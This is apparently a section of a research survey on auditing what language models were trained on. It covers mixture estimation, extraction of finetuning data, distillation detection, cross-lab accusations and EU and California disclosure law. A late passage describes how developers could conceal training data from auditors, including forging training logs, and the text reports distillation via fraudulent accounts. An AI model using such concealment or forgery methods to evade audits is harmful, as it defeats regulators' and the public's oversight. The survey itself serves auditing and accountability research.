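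These experiments differ greatly from an audit of a modern assistant. Both models are small, with just over 100 million parameters, and the "sources" are classes within one dataset, such as three-star and four-star reviews. A real finetuning mixture might combine code, mathematics and conversations from dozens of datasets. These could be easier to tell apart than star ratings, but nobody has tested WARP on them. The probes also came from the same collection as the training data, and the reference models were trained with the same procedure as the targets.

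Modern post-training has several stages with different objectives. Huang, Goyal and colleagues say it is an open question whether a straight line between the first and last weights is a useful substitute for the path the weights take through those stages.

### Weights and activations that reveal topics

Morris and colleagues also use the direction of the weight change, but they use it to find public text that could replace the finetuning data. Their method, SELECT, first uses the finetuned model to label a pool of public texts. The auditor then picks texts one at a time so that their combined gradients point from the base weights towards the finetuned weights.

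In one test, Morris and colleagues targeted a version of GPT-2 finetuned to sort AG News articles by topic. They selected 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them. The new model classified 80% of news articles correctly, compared with about 66% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training on the selected texts lowered the new model's perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 from training on the real data.

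However, the selected texts were hardly more similar to the real data than random texts. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between the two collections by comparing the meanings of their texts. Selection reduced this distance from 1.11 to 1.07 for AG News and from 1.331 to 1.329 for the Llama model. In a separate check, replacing all the selected texts with real training examples reduced it to 0.685. SELECT finds text that has a similar effect on the model to the real data. This is useful to someone who wants to copy the model, but it doesn't show what share of the data came from each source.

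It may not identify the right source either. For a model finetuned on DBpedia, a collection of factual articles, Wikipedia passages gave nearly the same accuracy (59.4%) as texts selected from DBpedia itself (60.3%).

Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text, can reveal the topic of the finetuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran unrelated web text through a model before and after finetuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this difference into related words, and also amplified it and added it to the finetuned model's activations, which made the model write text resembling its finetuning data. For a model finetuned on false facts about baking, the related words included "culinary", and when the amplified difference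 was added, the model answered a request for a joke with a baking manual.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the finetuning for 91% of 33 models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and were each finetuned for a narrow purpose. The agent had information from activation differences and could ask the models five questions. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences did so for 39%.

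This method can recover the topics in the finetuning data but not their proportions, and it depends on the data being narrow. Ordinary finetuning for chat left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary web text for every ten finetuning examples, the traces became much weaker, and with equal numbers of each, the agent mostly failed.

The strength of a trace therefore depends on the mixture, but it would be hard to convert into a share of the training data because the relation differs between models. Adding one web text for every ten finetuning examples removed the trace almost entirely from a small Llama model, while some relevant words remained in a Qwen model even with twice as many web texts as finetuning examples. The last stage of training can also mask the traces of earlier stages. Minder and colleagues got similar results whether they compared the narrowly finetuned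 model with its chat model or with the original base model, even though the second comparison also included all the chat training.

### Extracting finetuning examples

An open model can also reproduce some of its finetuning data. Developers usually introduce the chat template, the markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins, only in post-training. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model generated a question and then answered it.

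Barbero and colleagues generated a million such texts and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 examples in Ai2's finetuning data. To find matches, they used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Many of the generated texts were close copies. For instance, one mathematics question differed from a real example mainly in its wrong multiple-choice answers. Matching the texts character by character misses cases like this, and they estimate that it undercounts the copied data by at least a factor of ten.

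Models can also reproduce data from reinforcement learning word for word. Open-Reasoner-Zero did this with some of the public questions it was trained on. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising, because reinforcement learning does not directly train a model to repeat the questions.

An auditor could sort the extracted texts by source and count them, as for a base model, but the counts would probably be skewed. Some examples were much more likely to reappear than others, especially those that resembled text in the pretraining or midtraining data and problems that appeared in several versions in the finetuning data.

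Barbero and colleagues also finetuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples. On most benchmarks, it did about as well as a model finetuned on the real data, but it scored 50% instead of 66% on a test of following instructions. They suspect that the extracted data had too few examples of instruction following. The extracted examples were also shorter, totalling about 850 million tokens compared with 1.3 billion in the real data.

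Identifying the copies requires the real dataset, which an auditor of an undocumented model would not have. The method also requires control over the chat template, which users of closed models do not normally have.

### Telling assistants apart by their answers

An auditor of a closed model has to rely mainly on its answers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five assistants available in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the right assistant for 97.1% of new answers, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was still 88.9% when they removed punctuation and shuffled the words, and 91.4% when another model paraphrased the answers. The assistants therefore differ in both vocabulary and content.

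A model can pick up these habits from another model's answers. This commonly happens in distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". When Sun and colleagues finetuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When they finetuned two copies of one base model on answers from two different teachers, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

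A model's style is not enough to identify the model whose outputs it was finetuned on. Sun and colleagues left out one assistant at a time, trained a classifier to tell the others apart, and checked which of them the missing assistant most resembled. The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, but it could only choose among the assistants it was trained on, so this shows only that ChatGPT was the closest match available. The resemblance also doesn't show which model was trained on the other's outputs. When ChatGPT was left out, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, which Microsoft released several months after GPT-4o.

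Mansour and Heckel found a more specific similarity between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. They gave several assistants prompts from OpenHermes, a public finetuning dataset, and trained classifiers to tell each pair's responses apart. A small classifier separated most pairs fairly well, but for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o it was wrong 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. A much stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time on this pair. The two were much easier to tell apart on prompts from Alpaca and UltraChat, two other public datasets.

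Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek's finetuning data may have included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. To test whether such data could make a model resemble GPT-4o, they finetuned a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 of the prompts. On new prompts from the same dataset, the stronger classifier's accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. Distillation can therefore make two models harder to distinguish, but DeepSeek's similarity to GPT-4o could still have other causes.

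Similar answers can have several innocent explanations. Two developers may train on the same public datasets, such as OpenHermes, which consists of synthetic text and which a developer could have used without ever querying GPT-4o. Web crawls also pick up chatbot answers that people have posted online, and developers may reward the same clear, heavily formatted style. Shared use of a public dataset could explain why the similarity is much stronger on OpenHermes. The other two explanations account for this less easily, because they would apply to most prompts.

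None of these comparisons measures what share of the finetuning data was copied from the teacher. A model finetuned on 30,000 copied answers might be as hard to distinguish from the teacher as one finetuned on a million, depending on what else was in the data.

### Testing for distillation

Comparing the student with an earlier model gives stronger evidence. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from each possible teacher and measure the student's loss on them. They compare this with the loss of an earlier model from the same family, which serves as a reference, as in membership inference. The teacher whose answers show the largest drop in loss from the earlier model to the student is the most likely source.

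Rawat and colleagues finetuned small models on answers from three teacher models and kept the 19 that improved. Their method identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models whose developers had said they trained them on R1's answers. However, it failed on all seven when it had only the final answers, without R1's reasoning traces, the working that the model writes out before its answer. Many closed models hide their reasoning or show only a summary, so they would be much harder to identify as teachers.

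The method is less reliable when the true teacher may not be among the candidates. The auditor then needs a threshold for how far the best candidate must be ahead of the second. Rawat and colleagues tested each model once with its true teacher on the list and once without, so an auditor who always gave the same answer about whether the teacher was listed would be right half the time.

| Test of the threshold | Accuracy |
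|---|---|
| Their own models, with the threshold chosen on the same models | 85.5% |
| The same threshold on the seven public models | 53.6% |
| Their own models, threshold chosen without the student tested | 82.9% |
| Their own models, threshold chosen without the teacher tested | 60.5% |
| Public models, threshold chosen without the student tested | 92.9% |

The threshold works well if the auditor already has examples of students of the same teacher, but badly for a new teacher, which is the more likely case when an accusation first arises.

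Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to models with disputed or unknown origins. Among the candidate teachers, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and OpenAI's o1 was near the top for DeepSeek-R1. For OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, the best matches were DeepSeek-R1 and an earlier version of QwQ. But the researchers had no suitable earlier model to compare gpt-oss-120b with, so they used GPT-2 XL, which is many years older. They describe all these results as preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

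Even a clear result is weak evidence of how much data the student was trained on. In one experiment, the true teacher was already the best match after the student had trained on 32 examples.

*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tries to identify the particular data used to distill a model from the probabilities of the tokens the model outputs. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) tests whether a student model learned from a given teacher, without needing access to the teacher's weights, and also covers text-to-image models. Neither method is designed to estimate how much of the training data came from the teacher.

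### Accusations and responses

Unlike outsiders, the owner of a closed model can use its own usage records as evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It describes evidence from internet addresses, request details, shared payment methods and similar records, not from the style of the rival models' answers.

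These figures show how much text the accounts requested, not how much of it the developers used for training. If the exchanges attributed to Moonshot averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 3.4 billion tokens, more than twice the size of OLMo 2's finetuning data but less than 0.1% of a 5-trillion-token pretraining run.

In September 2026, US agencies alleged that Chinese firms had distilled American models "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later that month. Some researchers had already objected in July that there was no evidence for such claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s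 Kimi K3* (2026).

The accused developers had not responded by 20 July, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*). The Chinese government responded that month by accusing American firms of training on the output of Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). In September, its Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

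## Why different training recipes can look the same from outside

A finished model's behaviour depends on the mixture of training data, the order of the data, the number of passes over it, the post-training and the settings for generating text. An outsider sees only the combined result. If two recipes produce models that give the same probability to every possible answer to every prompt, no test of their answers can show which recipe the developer used.

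More queries help when an auditor has too little text, but they cannot distinguish training recipes that produce the same behaviour. Suppose 7% of one model's outputs are code and 8% of another's. With a sample of about 7,500 texts, an auditor can tell which model wrote them with 95% accuracy, and a larger sample makes mistakes rarer. But if both models write 7% code, because one developer used less code but placed it later in training, an auditor with a larger sample can only measure the 7% more precisely.

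Two different training recipes will rarely produce exactly the same model, but the resulting models can easily match on whatever the auditor measures. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison of several data mixtures for the stage of training that teaches Mellum2, a model built partly for completing code, to handle long documents. The mixtures gave very similar benchmark scores. Benchmarks are a coarse measure, so an auditor might still have been able to tell the models apart by their losses or generated text.

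Even someone who can inspect a model's weights may not be able to tell which data it was trained on. Training software usually computes each update from the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that two datasets with no examples in common can therefore lead to the same weights.

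As a simple case, suppose a linear regression model predicts y as w times x, and w is currently 1. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to (wx − y)x. This is −2 for both x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 3, so the two data points change w by the same amount. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that whole curves of alternative points give exactly the same update in linear regression.

These results show that alternative datasets exist, but they don't show that a developer training on trillions of tokens would arrive at one by chance. The causes below don't depend on that happening.

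### Sampling temperature

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's likely choices more or less dominant. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling.

Suppose a model has learned its training mixture perfectly. A large source supplies 80% of the mixture, spread evenly over 1,000 texts, and a small source supplies 20%, spread evenly over 100 different texts. Each text from the large source has a probability of 0.0008, and each text from the small source has a probability of 0.002. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives

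- large source: 1,000 × 0.0008² = 0.00064
- small source: 100 × 0.002² = 0.0004.

The large source's share of the output is 0.00064/0.00104, or about 62%, and the small source's is about 38%. The small source gains share because its individual texts are more probable. A model trained on a 62/38 mixture of the same texts and sampled at temperature 1 would produce the same output.

Real systems apply temperature to one token at a time, which can have the opposite effect. If the first token settles which source the text comes from, the software squares 0.8 and 0.2, and the shares become 94% and 6%. The result depends on where the texts start to differ:

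| How the software applies a temperature of 0.5 | Large source | Small source |
|---|---|---|
| To whole texts | 62% | 38% |
| To each token, when all texts from a source share a first token | 94% | 6% |
| To each token, when only the small source's texts share a first token and every other text has its own | 2% | 98% |

In the last row, the small source's first token has a probability of 0.2, while each of the other 1,000 first tokens has only 0.0008. A source whose files all start with the same header could gain this way.

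Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power generally gives a different distribution from raising each next-token probability to the same power, and they call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. In their example, one text beginning with "a" has a probability of 0.40, and two texts beginning with "b" have 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.9, but only the ratios matter.) Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours "a" as the first token, by 0.16 to 0.125, because the two "b" texts are squared separately and then added. Squaring the first token's probabilities favours "b", by 0.25 to 0.16, because the two "b" texts are added before squaring.

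Sampling temperature biases the estimate of the training mixture in a direction that is hard to predict. Top-p, a related setting, discards the least likely tokens and can remove a small source from the output altogether. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated their finished Olmo 3 assistants at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which would be poor choices for estimating a mixture. Anyone with the weights can avoid the problem by sampling at temperature 1 with top-p switched off. Users of a closed model can do so only if the provider lets them control these settings.

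### Repetition

Suppose two developers each train a model on a trillion tokens. One uses 10 billion tokens of code four times, and the other uses 40 billion tokens of code once. Code makes up 4% of the training tokens in both recipes, but only about 1% of the distinct text in the first. If repeated passes over the same code improve a model nearly as much as new code would, the two models will write similar amounts of code.

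Repetition prevents an auditor from converting a source's share of the training data into an amount of distinct text, though it does not necessarily bias an estimate of the share itself when repeats are counted.

The two counts are also not interchangeable when a developer repeats text many times. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the benefit of repetition drops quickly after a few repeats, and they limited most repetition to between four and seven passes. An auditor who measured losses on new code would probably underestimate the share of a heavily repeated code dataset. Measuring losses on the repeated files themselves would probably lead to an overestimate, because the model would have partly memorised them.

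Developers may also repeat text unevenly within a source. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which they discard the worst 40% of web pages on a topic and use the best 5% seven times. That 5% supplies as many tokens as 35% of the original pages would in one pass. An auditor's sample of ordinary web pages would not closely resemble this text, so the label shift assumption would fail and the estimate could be biased.

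Hayes and colleagues found that repeated text is easier to detect, so the weights help if the auditor has the dataset. Without the dataset, the auditor needs the developer's records of what the model was trained on.

### Order and stages

Text near the end of training can affect a model far more than its share of the tokens suggests. Olmo 3 7B scored 23.5 on a group of mathematics benchmarks after 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, and 59.8 after another 100 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining mix included about 19 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics, but mathematical web pages and synthetic mathematics together rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of all the tokens up to that point. An auditor who inferred the amount of mathematics in the training data from the model's ability would be badly wrong.

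The comparison overstates the effect of order alone, because Ettinger and colleagues chose the midtraining data to improve this kind of score. The scores also measure ability, and a model can get better at mathematics without writing more of it unprompted.

In another experiment, they ran short midtraining trials on conversations that included chat-template markers. The resulting models consistently wrote these markers in their answers. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.4% to zero, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. Replacing the markers with ordinary text mostly avoided the problem.

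These markers were new to the model, so they may be an extreme case. Luo and colleagues estimated Olmo 3's web share at 75.4%, close to the 76% in pretraining and far from the 27.5% in midtraining. If they used the final base model, data seen late in training did not dominate its output. The result doesn't show whether the order of the data matters if they used a copy from before midtraining.

The stages also vary a lot between developers, so an outsider cannot assume a standard sequence. Ettinger and colleagues report that the long-document stage uses fewer than 20 billion tokens in some models and 840 billion in DeepSeek V3.1. Meta placed this stage before midtraining for Llama 3.1, Alibaba after midtraining for Qwen 3, and the developers of GLM 4.5 after supervised finetuning. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the developers of MiniMax-M1 used a much longer late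 stage, training an existing model on a further 7.5 trillion tokens.

The mixture can change gradually as well. Chen and colleagues list several multilingual models whose developers used a temperature formula to give less common languages a larger share than they had in the collected text. For one of them, mmBERT, the developers changed the temperature twice during training. If 80% of the collected text were in one language and 20% in another, their three settings would give the less common language 27.5%, then 33.3%, then 39.7% of the training text.

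If data seen late in training has extra influence, the order of the data biases an estimate of the overall mixture. The estimate also has no single correct answer to be compared with unless the auditor and the developer agree on which training stages count. Copies of the model saved at the end of each stage would help a great deal, because the auditor could make a separate estimate for each. Ettinger and colleagues released such copies, along with the data and training logs.

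A model's final weights alone contain some information about the order in which it saw its training data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) finetuned a model on six datasets in turn and found a direction in its activations that tracked how recently it had seen each one. But from the fourth stage onwards, the first dataset looked the same on this measure as datasets the model had not yet seen. An auditor relying on this measure could wrongly conclude that the developer had never used the earliest data.

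Differences between training stages can also be misleading. In *OLMo-Detect*, one of the best membership tests had an average AUC of 0.59 on pretraining data, 0.78 on midtraining data and 0.67 on post-training data. The researchers attributed the higher midtraining score to the curated mathematics in that data, rather than to midtraining leaving stronger traces.

### Post-training

Post-training makes a model's answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using three kinds of assistant that Ai2 made from the same Olmo 3 base model. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models are trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers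 differed in meaning.

The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Assistant | Supervised finetuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

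The Think and Instruct models lost their diversity at different stages and on different data, but ended up with almost the same amount. Someone who measured only the finished models' diversity could hardly tell the two recipes apart. (Ai2 made the first Instruct model from the first Think model, so its smaller loss includes a partial recovery.)

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models' stories were much less varied, and with most ways of prompting, larger tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. An auditor could therefore get different results from two sizes of assistant even if their pretraining mixtures were the same.

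Base models can show the same tendency more weakly. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that some prompts make base models converge on the answers assistants prefer, and concludes that finetuning amplifies this convergence but doesn't create it. Using a base model therefore reduces the problem, but the auditor still has to choose prompts carefully.

None of these figures directly gives the error in a mixture estimate. A model could give nearly the same answer each time it receives a given prompt and still draw on every source across many prompts. But post-training probably biases the estimate, because developers reward particular styles and subjects. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for ways to separate a model's original output from the effects of post-training.

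Repetition in a finished assistant's answers makes estimates of its training data less certain. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that 16 answers from a finished assistant contained, on average, the equivalent of about 1.8 distinct ones, compared with 3.4 for the base model. An auditor who treated the 16 answers as independent samples would be far too confident. More varied prompts would help, but the choice of prompts would then influence which sources appeared in the answers.

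If the developer has released the base model's weights, researchers can use them to avoid most of these problems. Changing how the assistant generates text is less promising. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, accuracy fell sharply on difficult tasks but diversity did not recover.

### Synthetic and rewritten text

Developers increasingly train on text that other models have written, often by rewriting existing documents. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, the datasets that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic supply about 57.5% of the tokens. Many of them could reasonably belong to more than one source:

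- **CraneMath** consists of mathematical web pages that Qwen 3 rewrote. It could count as web text, mathematics or the output of Qwen.
- **Reddit to Flashcards** contains 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit posts and comments. The Olmo 3 recipe lists no other dataset made specifically from Reddit.
- **Wiki to RCQA** contains 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that Qwen 2.5 wrote from Wikipedia passages. This is more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the pretraining mix.

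Encyclopedic text makes up 0.04% of the data over the two stages, or 0.09% if the Wikipedia questions count as encyclopedic. The web share of the midtraining mix is 27.5% if only the original pages count. It rises to about 35% with the mathematical pages that Qwen 3 rewrote, and to about 40% with another set of questions and answers based on Common Crawl.

A classifier would not apply any of these rules consistently. Mansour and Heckel's classifiers could often, but not always, recognise which dataset a text came from after a model had rewritten it. An auditor's classifier might therefore assign some rewritten text to its original source and some to a category with a similar style.

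How much of the training data came from each source has no definite answer without a rule for assigning rewritten text to a source. More samples from the model or access to its weights cannot settle this. With records of which documents and models the developer used, an auditor could calculate the shares under any such rule.

### Sources missing from the list

When an auditor uses a closed list of sources, the share of any unlisted source is wrongly added to the listed ones. Suppose the training mixture is 60% web text, 20% code and 20% legal documents, but the auditor's list contains only web text, code and books. The classifier identifies the three listed sources perfectly, but for legal documents it assigns an average probability of 0.5 each to web text and books. The estimate is then 70% web text, 20% code and 10% books, although the developer used no books.

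The confusion matrix cannot correct this, because it has no row for legal documents, and the auditor may not notice that anything is wrong. With three average predictions and three unknown shares, some set of shares always fits exactly as long as the matrix is invertible. The auditor gets a warning only if one of the shares is negative. Looking at the individual texts would be more informative, since the classifier might be unsure about a fifth of them.

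The estimate can be fairly good if the auditor knows which category to add. Luo and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models after replacing some of the training tokens with text from a collection used to test for toxic language. They added a toxic category to the classifier's list and estimated its share:

| True share of toxic text | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 22.7% |

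The estimates rise with the true share of toxic text but are always two to three percentage points too high. If the error is similar when there is no toxic text, an estimate of 2% or 3% would not be evidence that a developer had used any. Luo and colleagues also knew exactly what they had added, whereas an auditor of an undocumented model would have to guess.

A missing source biases the estimate however much text the auditor collects. The auditor cannot identify the missing category from the weights, although having them makes it easier to test for a suspected dataset. A complete list of the training data would solve the problem.

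### Deliberate concealment

A developer who wanted to mislead an auditor could use most of these effects on purpose. Post-training or an output filter could keep a model from producing text that resembles a particular source. Withholding token probabilities would rule out methods that measure losses. Training the tokenizer on different data from the model would mislead anyone who used the tokenizer to estimate the model's data mixture. Developers do all three for ordinary commercial and technical reasons, so none of them is evidence of an attempt to mislead.

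Two studies of other questions provide the closest measurements of how well concealment might work. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary web text into the data for narrow finetuning mostly kept their AI agent from identifying the finetuning's purpose. Duan and colleagues found that two of the membership attacks they tested missed most training passages once a few words had been replaced. Neither study measured how these changes affect estimates of a pretraining mixture.

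A developer could also falsify the training records. Thudi and colleagues consider a developer who has to prove that a model did not learn from certain data. The developer gives an auditor a log of the batches used and copies of the model saved during training, and the auditor repeats some of the steps to check that they lead from one copy to the next. To cheat, the developer looks for batches that exclude the forbidden data but would have produced nearly the same updates, and logs those instead. The researchers report that they could do this for standard models and datasets.

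The substitute batches reproduce the updates only approximately. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that the developer would blame the mismatch on differences in hardware and software, which cause small discrepancies even in honest records. The forgery therefore succeeds only if its errors are within the range the auditor accepts as normal. Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors need evidence of how the developer actually carried out the training, because neither the final weights nor a plausible log can prove that particular data was absent.

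## Using estimates to check what developers say

An auditor can compare an estimate of a model's training mixture with the developer's account if that account is specific enough. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to publish information about their training data, but neither requires them to state the share of each source.

### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. The summary has to cover every stage of training, including post-training, but developers do not have to give "the exact mix and composition of data sources". They report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion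 to 10 trillion (a ten-thousandfold span), or more than 10 trillion.

The other questions depend on where the data came from:

- For public datasets, the developer names each "large" one. A text dataset is large if it exceeds 3% of all the public text datasets used for training.
- For websites it crawled itself, the developer lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.
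- For data licensed from rights holders, the developer says only whether it has such deals and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
- For synthetic data, the developer names any models on the market that generated it. Using a model to clean or label data does not count.

The 3% rule comes closest to a statement about shares, because any public dataset missing from the list should have been below the threshold. But developers measure datasets for the form after filtering, apparently without counting repeats. Olmo 3's developers, for example, had a pool of about 9 trillion tokens. If all of it counted as public datasets, the threshold would be about 270 billion tokens. Their 137 billion tokens of code would then have been too few to list, even though repetition raised code to 6.9% of the training tokens.

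The rule about websites is unclear too. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, noted that developers could apply the 10% to each type of content separately or to everything together, and that the Commission had not decided how to measure size.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office checks whether developers have filled in the form correctly, but its notice rules out checking whether they used particular works.

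Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and had contacted developers who had not published a summary.

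California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), it requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. These include the sources, the collection dates and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Developers must also give the number of data points, but they may use general ranges.

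xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also made several constitutional claims, including one based on free speech (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*). In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional.

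xAI appealed, and Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes it as calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom". California replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). This matters because US courts generally give commercial speech less protection, and Lawfare expects the ruling to affect other AI transparency laws. In July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year.

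### What developers have published

Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any EU summaries by early March 2026. That changed around the start of enforcement. As of 7 August, AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and it includes another 46 models that the lab believes should have one.

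The lab grades each summary from A+ to F. The small developer Pleias has the best grades. The summaries for language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google get a C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. In August the lab found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. It also criticised phrases such as "may use", which leave readers unsure whether a developer did something.

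OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a summary can contain. OpenAI ticked the top size range for text and named one public dataset, Common Crawl, without saying which of its many releases it used. The form asks for domain names, but OpenAI described types of website, such as patent repositories and government resources. It named three of its own models as sources of synthetic data and said it also used unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". It reported "strong English coverage" in its answer on languages.

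The size ranges do little to distinguish models. Maynard, who collects the summaries on a personal blog, compared 11 of them and found six in the top range for text and five in the middle range. The top range included Grok 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only 3 billion parameters. Developers can give more precise figures, as NVIDIA does for its Nemotron 3 Super model, reporting a total of 15,573,172,908,990 tokens from 153 datasets.

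*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies and has separate criteria for the languages and the subject areas in their training data. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The score fell partly because the researchers raised the standard for several criteria (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can meet nearly all the criteria.

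### Which claims can be tested

An auditor can test a claim only if some result would contradict it. "Strong English coverage" could fairly describe a mixture with 40% English or 90%, so no estimate in that range would contradict it. An auditor could test the claim that at least 80% of the text tokens are English.

The table matches five more definite claims to the methods that come closest to testing them.

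| Claim | Method | Accuracy where the truth is known |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not use dataset X" | Dataset inference with a held-out set | Detected all 20 sources in Pythia's training data, with no false alarms in 20 tests |
| "Mostly English" | Tokenizer merges | Typical error of 0.015 to 1.7 points, but for the tokenizer's data |
| "About 15% code" | Generated text | Errors of 0.5 to 18 points on seven models |
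| "No more than 5% books" | Generated text | Error of 9 points on Olmo 3, and over 20 on a small model trained mostly on books |
| "No outputs of other models" | Change in loss on a suspected teacher's answers | 60.5% accuracy at telling whether an unfamiliar teacher was on the list, where guessing gives 50% |

"Mostly English" is the easiest of these claims to test because any share above half satisfies it. Llama's tokenizer was trained on a much more multilingual mix than the model was, but English still made up about 61% of the tokenizer's non-code text, by estimate. An auditor who mistook the tokenizer's data for the model's would therefore have judged this claim correctly, but not a claim of 90% English.

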